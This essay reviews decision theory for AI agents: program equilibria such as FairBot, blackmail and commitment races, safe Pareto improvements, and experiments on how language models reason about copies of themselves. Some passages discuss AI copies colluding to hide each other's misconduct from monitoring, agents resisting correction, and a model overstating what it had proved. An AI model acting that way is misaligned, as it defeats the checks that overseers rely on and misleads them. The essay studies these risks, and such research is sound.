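In the first column, the agent does what people want. In the second, each possible set of values also places weight on what happens in the world where the other set is correct, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies. Values that depend on mathematical facts can have this feature, because some computations are accurate models of worlds that don't exist. Nobody knows how common such values would be in a realistic prior, but the example shows that a UDT agent can believe a correction without changing its behavior.

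The theorem about UDT places no restriction on the agent's utility function, so it applies equally to good and bad goals. If fairness also holds for changes that people make, an agent will expect to gain nothing from a correction that forces it to act differently, and will often expect to lose, which gives it a reason to prevent the correction. Stability helps people only if the agent already has acceptable goals or is already willing to accept correction. Stability matters a great deal in the second case, because an unstable agent might remove its own willingness to be corrected.

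Demski, Hsia and Rapoport describe an AI system's willingness to be modified or shut down as trust in people. The system would have to be content to let someone do either, and have no wish to hinder, encourage or manipulate them. The paper's theorems cover an agent's trust in itself and do not show that it would trust people.

Demski's recent research starts from people's trust in AI. According to a page describing Demski's mentoring, perfecting decision theory now has lower priority than modelling something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. The new model represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and progress in AI with another, and Demski uses it to study when the first should trust the second. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores updatelessness. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski reports using Claude to develop results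 and check them in Lean, a process that several times exposed large gaps between what Claude had claimed and what it had proved.

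## Does an agent's decision theory change how it treats other agents?

An agent that keeps its decision theory through every rewrite still has to deal with agents that want different things. If they can predict its choices, for example by reading its code or running a copy of it, its decision theory can affect what they do before it acts. This can let agents cooperate where they otherwise would not, but it can also expose them to extortion or help AI systems work together against people.

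### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, and the programs receive one another's source code before choosing actions. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs such that no player can gain by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

The simplest cooperative equilibrium dates from the 1980s. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call its program CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

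Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one copy's code has an extra space. Looser checks of the code can be fooled. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as Oesterheld remembers it, contained those words and defected anyway.

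Programs like CliqueBot can also enforce lopsided deals. One player's program might cooperate 60% of the time and the other's every time, with both defecting against any other code. The first player then averages 3.8 and the second only 1.8, which is still more than the 1 the second would get by refusing.

None of this requires a new decision theory. A player submits its program before the other program reads it, so the choice of program has a causal effect on the other's behaviour. A player that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can therefore submit CliqueBot for the same reason it would rewrite itself before a predictor scans its code.

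### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could cooperate with opponents whose code differed from its own. Their FairBot looks for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

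Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This result is less obvious, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first, which suggests that both searches would fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

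Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". As before, □ means "is provable".

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot cooperates, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Together, these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. Line 3 follows from the programs' definitions, so arithmetic can prove it. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then also proves "A and B".
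5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor, allows two agents to trust each other here. The proof doesn't compare the two programs' code, so the programs can be written in different languages.

A small change to the design reverses the result. A program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, sounds more generous than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other. The proof is the same with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, because it doesn't depend on which outcome is better for the players.

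FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a constant defector. It looks for this second proof in a stronger system, which assumes that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators. Oesterheld said on AXRP that it is not obvious how bad it is to cooperate with such a program, since an opponent might choose at random between submitting one and submitting a program that checks how others treat it.

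### Searches that have to stop

No program can always determine whether a statement has a proof, so FairBot as defined cannot be implemented. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to k characters. If k is too small, two copies find no proof and defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that the two copies cooperate for every k above some threshold.

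The limited version works because a single general proof can cover every value of k. Applying it to a particular value adds little more than the digits of k to the proof's length, and the number of digits grows much more slowly than k itself. For large enough k, the whole argument therefore fits within the search limit. Critch extended the result to pairs of different programs, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit and has a higher limit when the opponent's code is longer.

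PrudentBot's second test is harder to limit in this way. It may require a proof that another program's search fails, and that proof can be longer than any proof the search covers. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to prove the outcomes of many pairings of programs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They left some pairings open because the outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs must be.

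Critch argues that FairBot presents a challenge to CDT. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Once one has proved that the other will cooperate, printing "defect" would not affect the other's answer, so CDT says it should switch. But FairBot would not have cooperated with a program that would switch, so the gain from switching was never available. A causal decision theorist can accept this and reply that CDT recommends submitting FairBot and letting it run. That reply works for someone who delegates the choice to a fixed program, but not for an agent that is still free to reconsider and whose own code the opponent reads, because the opponent can see that it will defect.

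Agents that rely on probabilities instead of proofs avoid the Löbian obstacle, but *prediction based robust cooperation* points out that they also lose the proof-based way of cooperating. A substitute called NicerBot cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that its opponent will cooperate. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because a player facing it could cooperate a little less often and still get full cooperation in return.

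### Copying a simulated opponent

An agent could also run its opponent's program and copy whatever it does. If both players try this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is to cooperate without simulating with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy the result.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the program plays against itself. The first copy usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each run has a 5% chance of ending this chain of simulations, so the average chain has 1/0.05 = 20 runs, and about 0.6% of chains have more than 100. The last run cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate.

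Against a constant defector, the program cooperates 5% of the time. The defector gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20 on average, compared with the 3 it could have had by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as ε is at most ⅓. Above that, a player could gain by submitting a program that occasionally defects. A smaller ε gives defectors less but requires more computation. At ε = 0.01, the average is 100 runs. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of them.

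*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program also cooperates with FairBot. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the simulating program will too, so by Löb's theorem both cooperate. PrudentBot must be adjusted to accept a 95% chance that its opponent defects against a constant defector, since the simulating program never defects with certainty. This compatibility matters because independent designers are unlikely to choose the same method.

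*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies simulation because it may be more practical than proof for modern AI, since it can be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. With three players, however, each run has to simulate two others, so at ε = 0.05 it starts 1.9 further runs on average and the simulations multiply instead of dying out. Cooper and colleagues' programs achieve a much wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's, and wider still if all the programs can see the same random numbers.

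### Predictors that want something

Predictors can also use what they know to take an agent's money. Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe one way in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. The letter explains this rule.

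This case, XOR blackmail, has the same structure as Soares and Fallenstein's message about a possible scandal. In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two". Here too, an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites.

A homeowner who follows functional decision theory (FDT) reasons that the output of her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. Suppose 1% of houses have termites. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. Someone who would refuse gets it only when she has termites, and her expected loss is $10,000, so the FDT agent refuses.

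A CDT agent refuses too, because paying cannot remove termites. The case therefore counts against EDT but does not favour FDT over CDT. Even an EDT agent would choose to refuse if it could fix its policy before any letter came, since the expected loss is $10,000 under a policy of refusing and $10,990 under a policy of paying. Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, objects to calling this blackmail, and the sender indeed threatens nothing. In ordinary blackmail, the harm depends on the victim's answer, but a CDT agent pays, as in the case of the stock trader and the virus.

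In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with Lewis that EDT recommends "managing the news". But they think Lewis chose the wrong example, Newcomb's problem, where FDT and other rivals of EDT reach the same verdict as EDT.

CDT does worse against a predictor that wants to catch the agent. Levinstein and Soares take an example from Ahmed in which Death perfectly predicts which of two cities the agent will go to and waits there. The agent values its life at $1,000. For $1 it can buy a coin that Death cannot predict and flip it to choose the city. Buying the coin is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499, and without it the agent is certain to die. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed. If it thinks Death is in Damascus with probability p, going to Aleppo seems worth $1,000p and staying in Damascus $1,000(1 − p). One of these is always at least $500,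 so on the standard versions of CDT the agent does not buy the coin. EDT and FDT agents both buy it.

### Commitment races

An agent can try to avoid exploitation by committing itself before anyone else does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this can end in disaster. His warning concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options arose. Such an agent gives in to anyone who has already made a credible commitment, even one made only to exploit the agent. It therefore wants to commit first, possibly before it has thought about what to commit to.

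The game of Chicken shows the problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and get −9 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

Suppose a driver can lock its steering wheel immediately, and believes there is a probability r that the other driver has already done so. Locking is worth −9 if the other driver has locked and 5 if not, or 5 − 14r on average. Waiting to look is worth 1 if the other driver has locked, since the first driver then swerves, and we assume it is worth 3 if not, or 3 − 2r on average. Locking is better whenever r is below 1/6. If both drivers believe r is that low, both lock their wheels and crash.

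In the game of Chicken, looking first is a disadvantage, because a driver who sees that the other has locked their steering wheel has to swerve. The usual advice to gather information before acting can fail in such cases. An updateless agent may refuse to reward a commitment made to exploit it, but two such agents with different starting beliefs could still stick to incompatible policies. Nobody has shown that a better decision theory alone solves this problem.

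*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence could resist such pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The remaining proposal would only prevent a small conflict between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

### Safe Pareto improvements

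If the drivers can make binding agreements, they could toss a coin to decide who swerves, and each would get 3 on average. But a driver who expects the other to swerve may refuse, hoping for 5 instead. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, changes to a game that leave no player worse off, however they would have played the original.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The second driver has a third option, conceding, with a payoff of 8 for the first driver and 0 for the second. Conceding is always worse for the second driver than swerving, so nobody expects it. The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their answers at the same time, then do what the agreement specifies for that pair of answers.

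| First driver, second driver | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of its 8. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2.

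Every payoff under the agreement is half the original plus 2.5. The two games therefore have the same strategic structure, so the drivers have no reason to write anything other than what they would have done in the original game. A driver who was sure the other would swerve still gets 5, and if they crash, both are better off than they would have been without the agreement.

The argument requires the drivers to ignore options that are always worse and to play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second requirement as an assumption. The drivers must also be able to make binding joint commitments and, in this example, to pay each other.

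They also need some unused source of value. Without the option of conceding, the two drivers' payoffs add up to 6 unless they crash, and to less if they do. No agreement could then make the crash less harmful while keeping the structure of the game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the players write. This makes an improvement possible in nearly every game where the total payoff can vary.

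Under the agreement, a crash harms each driver much less, but the race to commit first continues. Repeating the earlier calculation with the new payoffs gives the same threshold, so a driver still gains by committing first whenever r is below 1/6. The drivers must also reach the agreement before either commits to ignoring it.

Programs that can read each other's code may need less negotiation. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first work out what they would do by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome better for both.

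### What contracts and reputation already do

A sceptic can reply that people often cooperate without being able to inspect each other's reasoning, and that contracts and reputation already provide most of what these theories promise. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an enforceable fine of more than 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does, so a CDT agent will cooperate even with a stranger.

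Reputation can also sustain cooperation, without a court. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, with a probability d of another round each time, and both defect forever once either has defected. Cooperating yields an expected total of 3/(1 − d), while defecting yields 5 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating is therefore at least as good when d is ½ or more. Oesterheld's simulating program resembles tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

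Institutions also have some of the transparency that program games assume. Oesterheld's examples are laws, constitutions and policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. Trading firms keep their algorithms secret because one firm's gain is largely another's loss.

The reply is convincing for ordinary business between AI systems, where designers can use existing institutions without settling Newcomb's problem. It is weaker for one-off encounters that no court can police. Contracts also don't determine which of several good agreements the parties should make, which is the difficulty in Chicken. No court will enforce an agreement between AI systems to deceive the people who run them, so the agents' own reasoning may matter most in cases like this, where people least want them to cooperate.

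### Cooperation against human interests

Some safety methods rely on AI systems to check each other's work. Suppose two copies of a system can each report the other's misconduct or stay silent, and their preferences make this a prisoner's dilemma in which silence is cooperation. As in any prisoner's dilemma between copies, two CDT agents report each other, while two EDT or FDT agents stay silent. The EDT or FDT agents get a result they prefer to mutual reporting, but their silence defeats the check.

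So a theory that helps agents achieve their goals is safer only if people can accept those goals, or if the agents' interests do not conflict with the checks on them. Designers could try to remove the conflict by changing the payoffs. Joint silence is worth 3 to each copy in the example above, so if joint reporting were worth 4, even agents that reason together would report. But this works only if designers know what the agents value and can change their payoffs. CDT is not a dependable safeguard either, because repeated contact can sustain collusion between CDT agents just as it sustains honest trade.

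Duclaux and colleagues studied how such cooperation depends on what agents know about each other. In their simulated populations, eight simple programs played a prisoner's dilemma, and the more successful ones became more common. They defined transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removed. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% confident of facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the information came from opponents' behaviour, every population ended in mutual defection at 47% transparency and in full cooperation at 48%. When the required confidence was 50%, full cooperation began at 14% transparency.

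The sharp threshold depends partly on what the researchers assumed about the pairings they could not resolve, but high transparency led to full cooperation under either assumption. The programs are far simpler than real AI systems, so the percentages are weak evidence of where a threshold might lie in practice.

Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling what AI systems can learn about each other. This would hinder programs like FairBot, which need evidence about a particular opponent before they cooperate. It would do less to stop two copies that follow EDT or FDT from cooperating, because they need only believe that they are copies. Systems built from the same base model could easily come to believe that without seeing each other's code.

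## Which decision theory do trained AI systems follow?

Whether two copies of an AI system would cover for each other depends partly on how they reason about copies of themselves. Nobody writes a decision theory into today's language models, but a model might acquire one in training, or reason differently about different problems. Researchers have studied this by working out which decision theory reinforcement learning favours, asking models philosophical questions and having them play games.

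### What reinforcement learning favours

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies settings where an agent's rewards depend on its policy as well as its actions. One example is a self-driving car. If a car picks careful or aggressive driving at random each day, other drivers treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks better. Once people know that a type of car is always careful, they may cut it off, and its journeys take longer.

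In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability r that the agent takes one box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. The opaque box holds 10 with probability r and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box holds 5. On average, taking one box pays 10r and taking both pays 10r + 5. The policy as a whole pays

r × 10r + (1 − r) × (10r + 5) = 5 + 5r

The best policy is to always take one box, which yields 10. But taking both boxes yields 5 more at every value of r, so a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each action ends up taking both and getting 5.

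Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward for an agent already following it. They prove that a learner that meets two conditions can settle only on ratifiable policies. The learner must become ever more likely to choose an action that it rates as best or very nearly best, and its estimates of expected reward must become accurate if its policy settles. Common methods such as Q-learning meet the second condition if they keep trying every action, adjust their estimates at a suitable rate, and face rewards that vary smoothly with the policy. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent with the same policy, the only ratifiable policy is to defect.

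Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem looks like causal decision theory (CDT), but whether a learner does so depends on what the predictor can see. If the predictor foresees the agent's actual choice, taking one box earns more on average, and the same learner will take one box. A learner that stops exploring may also keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both pays more. Earlier researchers showed that learners that score whole policies instead of single actions settle on the policy with the best average result. Some learners never settle. When Death predicts which city an agent will visit, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, and a learner that nearly always takes the action it currently rates highest can't do that.

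Oesterheld (2019) found that if an overseer assigns the rewards, the overseer's decision theory can also govern what the agent does. So reinforcement learning has no single built-in decision theory. The theorem also does not cover methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers often use to train language models.

### Asking models what they think

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors published a set of multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions test capability and have objectively correct answers, and another 130 are about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. Random guessing scores 40% on the capability questions. One capability question is whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before she faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would have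 a reason to buy one, because it would take both boxes if it saw the million, so the predictor would leave the box empty. If it couldn't look, it would take only one box, and the predictor would put the million in.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) recounts the original findings that models were more likely to favour one-boxing if they did better on the capability questions or scored higher on general tests. Later tests show the same pattern. Anthropic reported from its tests of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT (quoted in Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026), and it found the same with Claude Fable 5.

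"Favourable to EDT" mostly means "unfavourable to CDT", because few of the questions separate EDT from functional decision theory (FDT). Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's authors, reviewed the attitude questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding confounded questions left 17, and EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them. Cooper describes one of the confounded questions in the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. An AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and the model must say whether the assistant is obliged to warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily answer the same way.

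Models asked to name a decision theory usually name FDT. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred it in 100 out of 100 samples. These models were presumably trained on much of what FDT's supporters have written, so their answers may reflect that training text more than how they would act.

An informal test in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* shows how loosely a model's answers can be tied to a decision theory. Seven leading models of early 2026 all said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. When asked what they would do if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend taking both here. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001 = $991, and both are worth 0.99 ×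 $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010. The switch is therefore consistent with reasoning from principle, though the tester thought it suggested otherwise. Grok 4 worked out nearly the same figures and still took one box, which none of the three theories supports.

Every model that answered the smoking lesion problem chose to smoke, as FDT recommends. But Cooper found that Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking on a DTBench question with the same structure as a version of that problem. The tests used different Claude models, so the contrast is only suggestive. It may arise because models recognise famous problems and recall the standard answers. Disguised problems are therefore better evidence of how a model reasons than famous ones.

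### Training can change the answers

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. The model played prisoner's dilemmas against a player described in the prompt as the same model reading the same page. A player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the other player 2, so two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing.

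For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, for an average of −0.07, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, for an average of 1.07. Defectors average 1.13 more than cooperators in any mixed group, so training pushes the model towards defection, even though each answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this training method, but they describe the same drift towards defection.

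Narrow training in how to act changed what the model said about decision theory. After 70 training steps on 32 prompts, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

How much the model's answers changed depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. But when asked whether LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on FDT appeared, recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, it answered "no" every time, before and after training. Its reasoning suggests that it returned to the forum's usual view while working out its answer.

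One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that FDT would probably recommend defecting in this training set-up too. This is plausible because the model learns only from differences within a group, so a group where everyone cooperates gets no more reinforcement than one where everyone defects. The model may have learned a sensible response to an odd grading scheme and moved towards CDT because people associate CDT with defection.

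The experimenters say that companies are very unlikely to train models on games like this one. They designed the experiment to make the effect easy to observe. They expect ordinary multi-agent training to push models towards CDT more weakly and less consistently, though there may be far more of that training. They have no good estimate of how large the effect is in commercial models.

### Playing against a similar agent

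Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour more directly. They had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and defined this as how similarly the two reason about the same strategic problem. They also told it that each player was independently trying to maximise its own points and that the other player could see the similarity score too. Each model stated a probability for each action, and the researchers took ten samples at every similarity level.

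When the prompt left out similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Adding the score produced very different results.

| Model | Cooperation as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, and full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to none |
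| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The six models in the first row behave roughly as EDT recommends. GPT-5.4 mini reasons as a CDT agent would. When told that the other player is 100% similar, it notes that defecting is better whatever the other player does and concludes that both will defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses both EDT and CDT reasoning. In one sample at 80% similarity, it calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and in others it argued from dominance.

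Whether an EDT agent cooperates at a score of 60% depends on what the score means. A score of s could mean that the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates when s is above 50%. It could also mean that the players make the same choice with probability s and opposite choices otherwise. Cooperating is still worth 2s, but defecting is worth 3 − 2s, so the threshold is 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, with the first more common.

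Changing the payoffs helps to show which assumption drives behaviour. The researchers raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, keeping the gain from defecting against a cooperator at 1. This lowers the thresholds to 20% and 10% on the first assumption, but only to 60% and 55% on the second. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating almost always at scores between 10% and 30%, which fits the first assumption. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10, which shouldn't change behaviour under any of the theories, made no real difference. With more reasoning effort, Gemini also switched more sharply, close to the 50% that the first assumption implies.

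This is the best evidence so far that some models act on something like EDT, because they are unlikely to have memorised the quantities involved. Their written reasoning also supports this. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning and found that it mostly lacked concern for the players' total payoff. Appeals to the symmetry between the players became more common as similarity rose, reaching 96% in some cases. The models therefore seem to cooperate to increase their own payoffs rather than to help the other players.

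Other changes to the prompt had effects that no decision theory explains. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Gemma cooperated only at 0%, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. This sensitivity to the prompt may be specific to unfamiliar problems. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared the risky choices of 20 language models and found that framing a choice as a gain or a loss did not affect what the reasoning models chose.

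Models cooperated less with three players. In a game where each player could contribute to a common pool, DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time and Claude never did, though Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% similarity. In Chicken, models usually swerved about 90% of the time without a similarity score and nearly always with one. However, Gemma always went straight when told that the other driver was 0% similar. One rationale in the experiment was that a completely different driver would not make the same choice.

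### Real, imagined and random similarity

Kundu and colleagues invented the similarity score in their main experiment, then tried two ways of obtaining a real one. They gave five of the models questions on morality, personality, decision theory and expert-level academic subjects, and calculated how often each pair agreed. Separately, they showed each model another's answers and reasoning and asked it to judge how similar the two were. The models then played the prisoner's dilemma knowing only the score. In the table of average payoffs, 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation.

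| Questions used | Payoff with measured agreement | Payoff with the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

On the academic questions, the models rarely gave the same answers, but they still judged one another to be very similar, so they cooperated. Reading a well-argued explanation may be enough to make a model think that the writer reasons the same way it does.

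As a control, the researchers told models that the score compared coin tosses or dice rolls that an outside process had generated for each player, ignoring the players' own responses. A match between two such sequences is due to chance and does not help predict how either player will act. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the scores as noise, yet when the sequences matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

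An EDT agent should ignore such a coincidence, so the control weakens the claim that Gemini follows EDT. Gemini calculates correctly with the number it is given but doesn't check whether the number is meaningful. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by feeding fabricated scores to deployed AI agents. A model that cooperates as readily as an EDT agent but doesn't check the evidence would be easy to cheat.

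Kundu and colleagues cite experiments by Za, Panos and Cuheln that did not use an abstract score. Instead, models learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether a model predicted that the other player would reason the same way, not on whether the two were the same model. This is closer to what EDT and FDT recommend than simply favoring the same model would be.

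### Games with visible code

Language models can also play program games, in which the players submit programs that read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they also replaced every variable name with a meaningless string.

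They then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play one another over ten rounds of revision. Before each revision, a model could read its opponent's last program and see how the games had gone. They told some models only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Models told to avoid exploitation mostly wrote defences, while those told to deceive tried most often to exploit their opponents and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency.

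The programs used the opponent's code most in the first round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models soon switched from reading code to simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which need only the record of past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report any program that closely resembled FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

The researchers also used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-exploitative type or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins and could lower each other's scores by taking coins of the wrong colour. The type that simply maximised its own score always won that game.

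These results are weak evidence about which decision theory the models follow, because even a CDT agent has reason to submit a program that cooperates. But the experiments show that models can use the kind of transparency that program equilibrium requires, and that the goal people give a model can matter more than any decision theory it may follow.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It studies a game of sharing network resources and one in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Most models play the best response to a given utility function when told to. When told to maximise their own results over several rounds of a game that is not zero-sum, they tend to aim for the highest combined result instead of playing towards a Nash equilibrium. Among competing firms, such cooperation usually raises prices for customers.

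### No theory, or one acquired by accident?

One reading of this evidence is that language models have no decision theory. Gemma cooperates with a player described as 80% similar but not with one described as 20% different. Claude Haiku 4.5 argues for both sides of the same question in different samples. On this view, a model produces whichever familiar argument the prompt elicits, and it is premature to ask what would follow if it were a consistent EDT or CDT agent.

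The other reading is that models are settling on a theory that nobody chose. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* quotes the organisers of a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worry that AI companies may train their systems towards CDT without noticing. This would make those systems open to exploitation and worse at cooperating. So far the overall trend has been away from CDT and towards one-boxing, but nobody has shown that companies intended that either. Possible causes include training text, human raters' preferences, and better reasoning.

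The two readings are less opposed than they seem, because a disposition that a few words can change can also be changed by training. The Kimi experiment shows that training can do this by accident. The first reading is also becoming harder to defend for the strongest models. Gemini came closer to a consistent rule when it reasoned for longer, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named the same theory every time. But a model can name a theory without acting on it, and the models that Kundu and colleagues tested in games were mostly smaller and cheaper, so nobody yet knows whether the strongest models act on the theory they endorse.

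If they do, it is unclear whether that is good, because a lean towards EDT or FDT could also lead copies of a model to cover for each other. Companies that want to influence which decision theory their models follow would first have to measure how ordinary training affects it. The Kimi experimenters propose that one team build a more realistic training process that pushes models towards CDT, while another tries to prevent the shift. One method to test is inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that the task calls for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to repeat it in other tasks.
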